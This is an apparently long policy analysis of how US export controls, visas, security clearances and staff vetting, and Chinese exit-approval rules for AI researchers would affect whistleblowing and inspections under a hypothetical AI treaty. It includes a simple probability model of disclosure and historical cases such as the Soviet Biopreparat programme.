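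They also questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether the government could reply that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, since a rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to source code.

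Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later.

These doubts apply much less to people who work on the model itself than to customers who type questions into a finished one. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and the regulation directly covers source code and spoken explanations. Even if a court had ruled for Legion, Commerce might still have been able to keep foreign engineers away from the weights.

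### The proposal to bar foreign staff

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that some officials had earlier suggested going further and barring foreign employees of American AI laboratories from frontier models altogether. After companies objected, President Trump issued an executive order on AI on 2 June that did not include the ban. Just Security relays the report without naming the officials, and no published rule contains such a ban.

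Such a ban would disrupt the laboratories' work, since foreigners make up a large part of the workforce. The June order allowed for licences and did not affect permanent residents, so Albergotti (2026) went too far in writing that night, in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, that the same restriction at every laboratory might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all. Rozenshtein argues more narrowly that a ban could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the faults that worried the government.

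The government has kept the power to issue another such order. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the 2 June executive order, which invites companies to show new models to the government before release. A few days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that officials were already deciding which organisations could use certain models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House called the arrangement voluntary.

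### What such an order would mean for an inspector

No official has said how the June order would have applied to a treaty inspector, and none of the letters mentions one, so the effect can only be inferred from the definitions. An inspector sent by another country or an international body would normally be a foreign person. While an order like this was in force, a company would need a licence to show her the model, unless a treaty or a change in American law exempted her.

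The ordinary licensing procedure would work badly for inspections. Commerce would examine each inspector's background separately, and surprise visits would be impossible if the company had to wait for a decision. Officials could also block an unwelcome inspector by leaving her application unanswered. The letter of 26 June is a better model, because it cleared whole organisations and their foreign employees. A similar exemption could name an inspectorate once and cover all its staff. But Lutnick kept the power to remove any organisation from his list, and an inspectorate would be of little use if it could lose access whenever it found something awkward.

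Interviews raise the same problem even when no such order is in force. An American engineer who describes a controlled training method to a foreign inspector has released technology, whether they meet in San Francisco or Geneva. She could probably still report that her employer had trained a model on an undeclared cluster, since that doesn't tell anyone how to build anything. Logs, code and a detailed account of the method would make her report more convincing, but they are more likely to contain controlled technology. If they did, she could be prosecuted for exporting it without a license, even if she were protected from her employer as a whistleblower.

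US export controls do not currently cover most of what an inspector would ask about, but the June order shows how quickly that can change. The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on a Friday afternoon, and by that night nobody could use the models.

### Visas for Chinese students and skilled workers

Visa rules affect contact earlier, by deciding which researchers can come to the United States. Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of drawing on civilian technology for its armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation doesn't list the organisations, so applicants may not know beforehand whether their old university makes them ineligible. It has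 no end date, and President Biden left it in place.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields", which he did not specify. Trump soon softened this position, and in August spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. Chinese students deciding where to do a doctorate in machine learning had little way of knowing which statement would become policy.

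In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. The order was to expire after 12 months unless he extended it. A leading AI company can afford that fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a university or small research institute may not be able to.

The fee did not apply to people who already held the visa, but this was unclear at first. Microsoft, Amazon and other employers told their H-1B staff to stay in the United States and those abroad to hurry back. This kept people from leaving the country for a weekend, until the government clarified the order.

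None of these measures was written with inspectors in mind. An inspector would probably travel on an official visa, which the student and H-1B rules don't affect, and Proclamation 10043 exempts people whom the United States must admit under international agreements. The visa rules limit inspectors less than they limit the informal contact through which researchers learn who works on what.

### What happened to conferences

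NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, met in San Diego in 2025 and added a second official site in Mexico City. The organisers said they added it because attendance had grown very quickly and some participants had had difficulty getting visas for earlier meetings.

Visas were therefore part of the reason for the second site, but the site is weak evidence of the effect of the 2025 measures. The difficulties the organisers mentioned were older and not confined to the United States. Canada refused visas to a number of African researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS in Montreal in 2018 and Vancouver in 2019. The H-1B fee cannot have influenced the decision, since the organisers announced the Mexican site before Trump imposed the fee. A second site also changes who meets whom. A Chinese researcher who goes to Mexico City can present her paper, but she won't meet the colleagues who went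 to San Diego.

Moving a conference out of the United States helps researchers who can't get American visas, but Chinese exit approval could undo some of this benefit. The reported Chinese rule covers trips to any country, so a researcher denied approval couldn't travel to the new location either.

### Entry controls and exit controls

American rules mainly limit who may enter the country and what foreigners may see. An American citizen at Anthropic can fly to Geneva and meet a foreign inspector without asking permission, although the law limits what controlled technology she may describe there. Chinese rules limit who may leave, and a researcher on China's list reportedly needs permission for the trip itself, even if she plans to discuss only published papers.

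A verifier's harder task in the United States would therefore be to get inspectors into the country and allowed to examine the models, while in China it would be to meet a researcher where her government could not watch. China could also create the obstacles found in the United States, since its draft export controls cover unpublished training methods and its new exit-entry regulation allows it to refuse entry to certain foreigners.

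Both governments have also acted through private instructions. The June order was a letter to one company, and Chinese officials reportedly notify the people on their list individually. But in the American case, Anthropic published a statement the same night, a customer went to court 11 days later, and members of Congress questioned the responsible official in July. Nobody has publicly challenged a decision under China's exit-approval scheme, and outsiders don't know whether anyone can.

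Chinese citizens who work at American laboratories may face restrictions from both countries. If they leave the United States, they may have trouble getting a visa to return. If they visit China, the authorities there could stop them from leaving, as they did with the founders of Manus. Such a researcher might know a good deal about frontier work in America and still have colleagues in Beijing, which would make her a valuable source for a verifier, but she has reason not to leave the United States.

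## Security clearances and vetting for AI staff

Americans who hold a security clearance need permission for private trips abroad. A clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information, and it brings continuing duties, including lifelong secrecy. Most people who build frontier AI models probably don't hold one, although their employers have begun to vet staff more closely.

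Vetting and classification often go together, but they affect a verifier differently. Vetting determines who gets access to sensitive work, while classification limits what those people may say afterwards. A company can vet its engineers thoroughly without any of their work becoming classified.

### What a clearance requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules on travel and contacts in *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3), which took effect in June 2017. The rules bind everyone with access to classified information, including contractors and outside experts.

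Before a private trip abroad, a clearance holder must submit an itinerary and wait for approval. She must also name any foreign travelling companions and list planned contacts with foreign governments, companies or citizens, with a reason for each. After the trip, she must report any unplanned contacts. The agency may refuse a trip it considers an unacceptable risk to her or to classified information.

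SEAD 3's travel rules for clearance holders are the closest American equivalent to China's reported exit approval, but they are easier to escape. Violations carry administrative penalties, such as loss of the clearance, and the directive does not instruct border officers to stop anyone. An engineer can also give up her clearance and travel as she likes, while a Chinese researcher whom officials have listed as important to the country has no known way to get off the list.

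Agencies may waive advance approval for some trips. In *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, the Defense Department's security agency (DCSA) counts over a million cleared employees at 12,000 contractor facilities and acknowledges that reporting all their trips one by one is difficult. With so many travellers, officials probably don't examine every itinerary closely.

A clearance holder must report three kinds of foreign contact: unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, a continuing close relationship with a foreign national, and any contact in which she and a foreigner exchange personal information. Limited or casual contact in public is exempt. Her agency sets the rules for contact that is part of her job. Colleagues must also report one another for such things as unexplained wealth or behaviour that raises doubts about someone's eligibility. ODNI's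 *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing on the directive, says that after several espionage cases co-workers said they had noticed unusual behaviour but had not known whom to tell.

Everyone signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, before seeing classified material. It binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. Anyone unsure whether something is classified must ask before disclosing it. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also sign an agreement to submit writings that touch on it for official review before publication. An ordinary clearance does not require people to submit every article or conference paper, though some agencies require this of their own staff.

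### How officials decide whom to clear

*Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), written at RAND for the US government, sets out the requirements for a US security clearance. An applicant must be a US citizen, and a government agency must sponsor her for a job that requires classified access. Investigators check her history, and an official decides whether she is eligible. She then enters continuous vetting, in which the government keeps checking for new concerns instead of waiting years for the next full investigation.

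Officials judge applicants by the common criteria in ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD 4). Walsh and colleagues list its 13 guidelines, which include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, drug use and the handling of protected information. Very few facts disqualify an applicant automatically. Officials weigh how serious and how recent a problem is, and whether someone could use it to pressure the applicant.

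Foreign influence is the guideline most likely to cause trouble for AI researchers. It concerns relatives, friends and business associates abroad who might divide a person's loyalties or expose her to coercion, according to *The Hazards of Being a Global Citizen and Doing Classified Work*, a guide by the law firm Tully Rinckey. An American engineer with parents in Shanghai and a former supervisor at a Chinese laboratory would have to explain both relationships. She might still get the clearance, but less easily than a colleague who had never worked or studied abroad.

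The citizenship requirement excludes many more people. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that it would keep a significant share of America's AI experts out of a government response to a crisis. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some are now citizens, and others are Americans who studied abroad, so the share who could not get a clearance must be lower. Even citizens wait several months for a Secret clearance and six months to over a year for the highest level, according to the institute.

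### How far clearances reach into AI companies

Most frontier development appears to be unclassified, although the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's foreign employees worked with Mythos 5 before the export-control order of June 2026 and again after Commerce relaxed it. Non-citizens cannot normally hold a clearance, so these employees could hardly have worked with the model if it were classified.

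Practice at OpenAI also looked unlike that of classified programmes, which give people access only to what they need to know. Anyone there with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to five unnamed people in a Reuters report that NDTV carried as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. A 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks criticised the laboratories for still operating like commercial technology companies and urged the government to treat them as strategic national assets.

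US Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A training method that a company develops with its own money for its own products would not normally qualify, however dangerous officials thought it was. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes such information secret from the start, even when a private person works it out. AI has no equivalent statute, and Congress would probably have to pass one before the government could classify private AI research in general.

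Government contracts offer an easier route to vetting AI staff. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers in 2025, and agreements with eight companies in May 2026. Engineers who adapt a model for secret military networks would need clearances, though those who trained the commercial version might not.

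President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 could extend secrecy further. Under the order, the government's voluntary preview of new models can last up to thirty days, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for which models are covered is classified. A company might therefore need a few cleared employees just to discuss whether its next model is covered.

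The other measure is *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued a few days later. It tells officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, plan high-security computing facilities, and begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. It doesn't say whether reservists will need clearances. If they do, a researcher who served for a few weeks would still be bound by the travel and contact rules in her ordinary job for as long as she kept the clearance.

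### Vetting without a clearance

NSPM-11 also gave officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint security tests and help with personnel vetting. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes the effort as voluntary, and the memorandum's published text doesn't require companies to have their staff cleared. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which the public can't read.

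In *Just Security*, Khawam and Schnabel proposed in July 2026 how companies could use this help. They would make vetting part of companies' technology control plans. The Commerce Department's guidance for such plans also asks for physical and information security, training and regular self-evaluation. The depth of the check would depend on the harm an employee could do:

| Access | Proposed check |
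|---|---|
| Most staff | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons or hacking ability | Review of substantive foreign contacts |
| The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards | SEAD 4 criteria, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

The middle tier borrows from weapons export rules. Reviewers would look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. Nationality alone would not decide the result. Khawam and Schnabel propose the scheme as an alternative to barring foreigners from frontier models, and for most staff it would be far less demanding than a clearance.

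California law complicates the plan. Employers in the state who buy an investigative report on an employee from an outside firm must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but an engineer who lost access might never learn why or be able to correct a mistake.

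Companies have tightened their own checks without waiting for the federal government. In October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Permanent residents are exempt from the deemed-export rule, so an export order against foreign persons would not have covered him. A review of his foreign contacts might have raised concerns because, according to the court filing, he was in regular touch with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. Security researchers responded to the arrest by calling for tighter limits on employees' access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*).

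In November Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring to counter insider risks. It has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Some of these details come from unnamed people.

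S. 5601, a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September, would require some AI contractors to report their staff vetting policies with each bid and recertify them every 90 days. It would apply to contractors with Pentagon business worth at least $100 million if they, or the developer of a model they use, had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. As *The Vanguard USA* describes it, the bill would not require staff to hold security clearances.

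Vetting could discourage staff from speaking to inspectors, even though it doesn't forbid them to. Reviewers who look for continuing contact with nationals of certain countries might count repeated meetings with a Chinese inspector against an engineer. Monitoring meant to catch spies would also flag an employee who was collecting documents to prove a treaty violation. States could use a treaty to ask companies to disregard authorised contact with inspectors when they review employees' access.

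### What a cleared employee may tell an inspector

Suppose a cleared engineer wants to tell a foreign inspector about a secret training run. If she plans to meet him in Geneva, she has to put the meeting on her travel form, which would reveal her plan to the government she wants to report. If he comes to California, she might not have to report a short public conversation, but she probably would have to report a series of private meetings. If his inspectorate gathers information on secret American projects, her agency could also treat it as a foreign intelligence entity, and she would then have to report any unofficial contact with it.

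What she says could then be a crime. Under the Espionage Act, knowingly passing information relating to the national defence to someone not entitled to receive it carries up to ten years in prison. Passing it to a foreign government or a foreign citizen, with intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or benefit another nation, carries up to life imprisonment, or death in limited cases. An inspector from a rival state would be a foreign citizen, and evidence that the United States was cheating would plainly benefit his government.

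In a classified programme, the existence of an undeclared cluster might itself be secret, so a researcher there could not safely give even the shortest useful tip.

American law gives cleared AI staff ways to report wrongdoing, but only to American authorities. An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an urgent concern to an inspector general (an internal watchdog), and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees. Other laws let defence contractors' staff report certain abuses to inspectors general and members of Congress. Federal law also prohibits agencies from revoking a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure. None of these provisions authorises disclosure to a foreign government or an international inspectorate.

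Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, and a secret breach of a ratified treaty might count as such a violation. But the engineer can't decide that herself and tell the inspector. She has to challenge the classification through official channels, and the information stays secret in the meantime. If the president had approved the project, her best hope would be that members of Congress objected strongly enough to stop it or make it public.

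### Protection for staff without a clearance

Employees who have never handled classified information face fewer legal risks, but the laws that protect them also favour domestic reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff at frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

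SB 53's special whistleblower protection does not cover most engineers. Someone who maintains servers and notices an undeclared training run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected illegality to public authorities. Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53's protections would survive unless a court or Congress overrode them.

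The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give federal protection to a wider group. As introduced, it covers employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let others steal AI technology, or a company's failure to deal with a serious danger. They could report to regulators, the attorney general or Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and her employer could not make her waive those rights. Like SB 53, the bill doesn't mention foreign inspectors.

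Legal protection may not remove the fear of losing a job. AP reports that in October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Colleagues who read their post may well become more cautious, even though it doesn't establish that OpenAI punished the three for reporting a danger.

Disclosing unclassified company secrets is also risky. Mint mentions that a former Google engineer was convicted in January of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. An employee who showed an inspector one document to prove a violation would be in a very different position, but she would still be giving confidential material to a foreigner. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected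 violation of law, but it would not protect her for giving the document to a foreign inspector.

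## The case that the restrictions weaken verification

Nobody appears to have published the full argument that restricting AI researchers' travel would weaken treaty verification. Papers on verification describe what inspectors need from staff but say little about exit approval, which is covered in press reports that don't discuss inspectors. The case has to combine the two, and the evidence it draws from reports on China comes largely from unnamed sources.

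A government that runs a secret AI project has to stop its staff from telling outsiders about it. Rules on travel and foreign contact help it do so, even if officials wrote them to protect trade secrets. They would weaken verification most where the verifier has few other ways to detect such a project.

### Where verifiers depend most on people

Scher's 2026 catalogue contains 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research. Eight target covert projects, 12 target declared developers, and five check what known chips are doing. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher ranks the mechanisms only within each group. Whistleblowers rank first for covert projects, followed by two kinds of intelligence gathering and then interviews.

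To use search warrants and inspections, inspectors have to know where to search. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, though Scher notes that no state has yet used this right. Inspectors with a similar right to inspect AI facilities would still need a reason to pick one building out of thousands, such as a tip from someone who works there.

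*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. According to the survey, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but nobody can fully rule out a hidden one. The survey suggests whistleblower programmes to complement technical detection.

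Chip company staff also protect the hardware checks. Someone with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because of approval rules and physical tests. A state that secretly altered monitored chips would need those people to stay silent.

### Speaking abroad and getting out

A researcher at a conference in Singapore can meet an inspector privately. If she needs exit approval, officials can block the trip, and if they allow it, they know when she is leaving and where she is going. They may also want an account of the trip afterwards. In 2025 Chinese officials told executives who chose to travel to report their plans beforehand and to brief the authorities on their return about what they had done and whom they had met. Taipei Times (2025) takes this from the Wall Street Journal, which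 relied on unnamed sources. Nobody has reported whether researchers on the 2026 list must do the same. If they must, a whistleblower who wanted to hide a meeting with an inspector would have to lie to officials who might already know about it.

Officials may also learn of an engineer's doubts before she leaves. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83 per cent made their final report to an outsider. If she followed this pattern, she would go to her manager first, and the authorities could then refuse her next trip without accusing her of anything.

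Requiring exit approval for relatives weakens the offer of asylum, because a family that can't leave China can't use it. It also weakens S visas, which the United States gives to informants and which Beri and Baker propose giving to foreign AI whistleblowers. An executive whose relatives need approval could defect alone and leave them to face the consequences. He could also ask for everyone to travel at once, but that request might arouse more suspicion than a family holiday did before approval was required.

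### Interviews and contact reports

An inspector can find contradictions more easily when interviewees don't expect the questions. If each researcher has to describe her interview to officials afterwards, the officials can prepare her colleagues for theirs. The restrictions would then help people involved in a violation agree on a story, even when every interview goes ahead.

Contact reports also help a government identify the source of a leak. If a verifier announces a violation in spring, and only four people on the project reported meeting foreigners that winter, investigators have a short list of suspects without intercepting any messages. American clearance holders face this problem too, because they must report close or repeated foreign contacts. Only four of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. That is too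 few to estimate a rate, but it shows that promising anonymity may not be enough.

### Recruitment abroad

Foreign intelligence services have used scientific travel to reach people in secret programmes. The CIA spent millions of dollars staging conferences around the world to draw Iranian nuclear scientists out of their country, according to ProPublica's *Spy Schools*. Its officers could then approach them individually and press them to defect. The CIA used conferences because the scientists had few other chances to leave Iran, as Longreads' *Scientific Conferences Are Filled with Spies* (2017) explains.

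Such defectors may have been very valuable. Hvylya's *CIA Defectors Enable Stuxnet, the Iran Deal and the 2025 Air Strikes* reports that their information contributed to a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the 2015 nuclear agreement and the American bombing of nuclear sites in 2025. The article is a second-hand account of a New Yorker investigation, so it deserves some caution.

If China keeps its leading researchers at home, foreign services lose the chance to meet them abroad. They can still intercept messages and break into computers, so intelligence gathering would probably suffer less than whistleblowing. The Iranian history also gives China a reason other than cheating to restrict travel. A government that fully complied with an AI treaty might still fear that a rival would recruit its scientists and use what they knew to sabotage its laboratories. A verifier therefore can't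 treat the restrictions themselves as evidence of a violation.

### Knowing whom to ask

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and the founder of another Chinese startup cancelled a trip to the United States after receiving instructions from Beijing. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* cites the Wall Street Journal for both cases. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the later controls will probably complicate international collaboration, which has been a strength of Chinese academic research.

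A verifier loses almost nothing from a single missed summit. Over several years, though, foreign researchers would know less about who leads which team in China, and they might never meet people who entered the field after the controls began. Publications would supply some of the missing information, but mostly about people who still publish.

The controls also make a researcher's absence from conferences harder to interpret. When many researchers need permission to travel, one who has joined a secret project looks much like one who was refused permission.

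### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much the loss of contact could matter. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI staff.

Suppose that *n* people know about a violation, and a share *a* of them get confidential contact with the verifier. Each person who gets it has a chance *p* of disclosing the violation, and nobody discloses without it. A randomly chosen member of the group then discloses with probability *pa* and stays silent with probability 1 − *pa*. If the decisions are independent, the chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − *pa*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disclosure is:

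1 − (1 − *pa*)^*n*

The table sets *p* at 0.5 per cent, or one person in 200.

| Informed staff | Share with confidential contact | Expected disclosures | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 1.5 | 78% | 44% |
| 300 | 10% | 0.15 | 14% | 1% |
| 30 | 100% | 0.15 | 14% | 1% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.015 | 1.5% | 0.01% |

Cutting contact tenfold lowers the chance of a disclosure about as much as cutting the staff tenfold. When the probabilities are small, that chance depends almost entirely on the product *npa*, the expected number of disclosures, so it hardly matters which of the three numbers the state reduces. The reductions also compound, and a state that makes both cuts lowers the chance of a disclosure from 78 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

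The last column matters because a verifier may not be able to act on one person's word. Most tips lead nowhere. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. With 300 informed staff, allowing contact with only a tenth of them lowers the chance of a second source from 44 per cent to 1 per cent, a much steeper fall than in the chance of a first source.

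The restrictions could also weaken deterrence. A government that expects a 78 per cent chance of exposure may decide that a secret project isn't worth the risk, but it may accept a 14 per cent chance. Other parties could consider the same odds before signing. American researchers without a clearance can travel freely, so the United States might expect to learn less from Chinese staff than China could learn from American staff.

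### Where the formula is too simple

Staff on the same project don't decide independently whether to disclose. They may share a loyalty to their country or a fear of the same security service, and one arrest can frighten all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole group is too loyal or frightened to talk, and otherwise each person with contact has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing. The average chance per person with contact is still 0.5 per cent. But with 300 staff and full contact, the chance of at least one disclosure is 48 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if they decided independently. If only a tenth of them have contact, the chance is 13 per cent, compared with 14.

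Shared loyalty or fear therefore makes people-based verification less reliable, but it also reduces the harm that travel restrictions do, because letting people travel wouldn't help if nobody on the project would ever talk. The verifier loses 35 percentage points to the restrictions in this version, compared with 64 in the simple one.

The formula also assumes that the people who keep their contact are a random sample. China reportedly decides who must get approval to leave by their importance to the country, so the best-informed are likely to lose contact first. Suppose 30 of the 300 can still meet the verifier, but each has a 0.1 per cent chance of disclosing because they know little. The chance that at least one of them discloses anything is then 3 per cent instead of 14.

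A violator that confines the secret to a few vetted and closely watched people lowers all three numbers in the formula. The smaller group reduces *n*, vetting selects people with a low *p*, and surveillance reduces *a*. If vetting halved *p* in the last row of the table, the chance of a disclosure would be about 0.7 per cent. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether protection, rewards and asylum could overcome a major effort to divide up the work and secure staff loyalty. Exit approval would give a state one more tool for such an effort, and a state that already has an approval system wouldn't need to build one for the project.

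### What happened in the Soviet Union

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large group can keep a secret for a long time. The treaty banning such weapons took effect in March 1975, with the Soviet Union as a party. Biopreparat, a network of laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation, did much of the work and employed several thousand scientists and technicians. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, first alerted Western intelligence to the extent of the programme when he defected in October 1989, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. The programme he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The University of Kent's *Biopreparat* dates the exposure of the programme's full extent to his defection and to that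 of Ken Alibek, a second senior insider, in 1992.

These figures allow a rough check on the illustration. If 3,000 people knew about the violation and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of disclosing it, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be less than one in a million. For there to be a 50 per cent chance that nobody disclosed it, each person's chance of doing so over the 14 years would have to be about 0.02 per cent. Many of the staff probably didn't know the purpose of their work, but if only 1,000 did, the figure would still be only about 0.07 per cent. A disclosure rate of 0.5 per cent may therefore be too high for a closed state.

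The calculation can't separate loyalty and fear from lack of contact. Pasechnik's history suggests that travel mattered. He began planning to defect in 1988 but had never been allowed to go abroad, and he got his chance on a trip in 1989, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik*, an unsigned online biography and a weak source. Accounts differ on whether he defected in Britain or in Paris, but they agree that he did it on a visit to the West, so the Soviet Union lost its secret after letting him travel.

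### Whether resentment would make up for lost contact

Restrictions might also make researchers angry and more willing to talk. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least ten of their 30 cases, though they found moral motives in at least 26. A verifier could hope that a scientist who missed her sister's wedding because of travel restrictions would be more willing to report her government.

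In the formula, resentment raises *p* while the restrictions lower *a*. If contact falls tenfold, each remaining person would have to become ten times as likely to disclose to leave the verifier no worse off. Beri and Baker's cases show no sign of so large an effect. Even if none of the ten people with a known grudge would have spoken without one, grudges would have raised the number of whistleblowers only from 20 to 30. Counting the nine people with unclear motives as resentful too would make the rise from 11 to 30, which is still less than threefold. The comparison is rough because the sample leaves out resentful people who never found a way to report.

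Resentful researchers may also leave for good instead of staying and becoming informants. The Business Times says the policy may push engineers with global ambitions to go abroad earlier in their careers. They would then know little about later secret work, and the people who stay might be more loyal on average.

The evidence from defections points to other motives. Pasechnik said he defected out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop the programme (The Spectator, 1993). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on a similar motive, since people on a secret AI project may fear what they are building. Restrictions don't remove that fear, but they leave worried researchers with fewer safe ways to act on it.

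The formula leaves out people who speak out at home anyway. In Russia in the early 1990s, the scientist Vil Mirzayanov publicly disclosed secret work on chemical weapons. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin then signed a secret retroactive decree to make those revelations a crime, according to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016). Another man who had spoken about the programme also expected to be prosecuted, because there had been so little international outcry. A conviction would have meant two to eight years in prison.

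## The case that verification can live with the restrictions

Verifiers can use technical checks as well as people. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, three technical and three based on people, and think any one of them, if fully built, could establish whether a state is complying. If they are right, restrictions on researchers would make verification harder but not impossible. The restrictions might also help, if governments that are confident their secrets are safe are more willing to admit inspectors.

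### Secrecy as a condition of agreement

States rarely admit inspectors who might take away their secrets. Baker and colleagues, drawing on earlier arms control research, write that verification methods have had to avoid leaks that create serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. Rivals have still disclosed a good deal within those limits. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. For decades, host states have escorted nuclear inspectors throughout their visits.

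An AI engineer can sometimes give away a valuable training method in a short conversation. A government that has stopped rivals from recruiting its researchers abroad may therefore be more willing to let inspectors question them at home. The motives that Bloomberg's unnamed sources gave for China's controls fit this argument.

Interviews can also be designed to protect secrets. The two sides would agree beforehand on what staff may disclose. Baker and colleagues would allow a general description of a suspected violation and whatever an inspector needs to investigate it further. They would forbid digital copies of models, data or code outside a secured system. An engineer could say that her team had trained a model in an undeclared building, and name the city, without explaining how the training worked.

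She may need to read the declaration to know that it is false, and the declaration is itself secret. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple procedure for this:

- The developer loads the relevant parts, such as training code and a list of which projects used which chips, onto an ordinary computer.
- The engineer reads them while a representative of each side sits in the room, where neither can see the screen.
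- The verifier takes away only a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It must match the fingerprint of the declaration that the developer submitted elsewhere.

The developer therefore can't show the engineer an accurate file and give the inspectors a false one. It also can't see which passages she lingers over, which makes her harder to intimidate.

The state guarding the secrets also decides what counts as a secret, so it could refuse any question about unpublished training methods or about buildings that belong to the armed forces. Even if a treaty settled the list of questions at the start, researchers would keep inventing methods the list didn't mention, and the state could declare each of them off limits.

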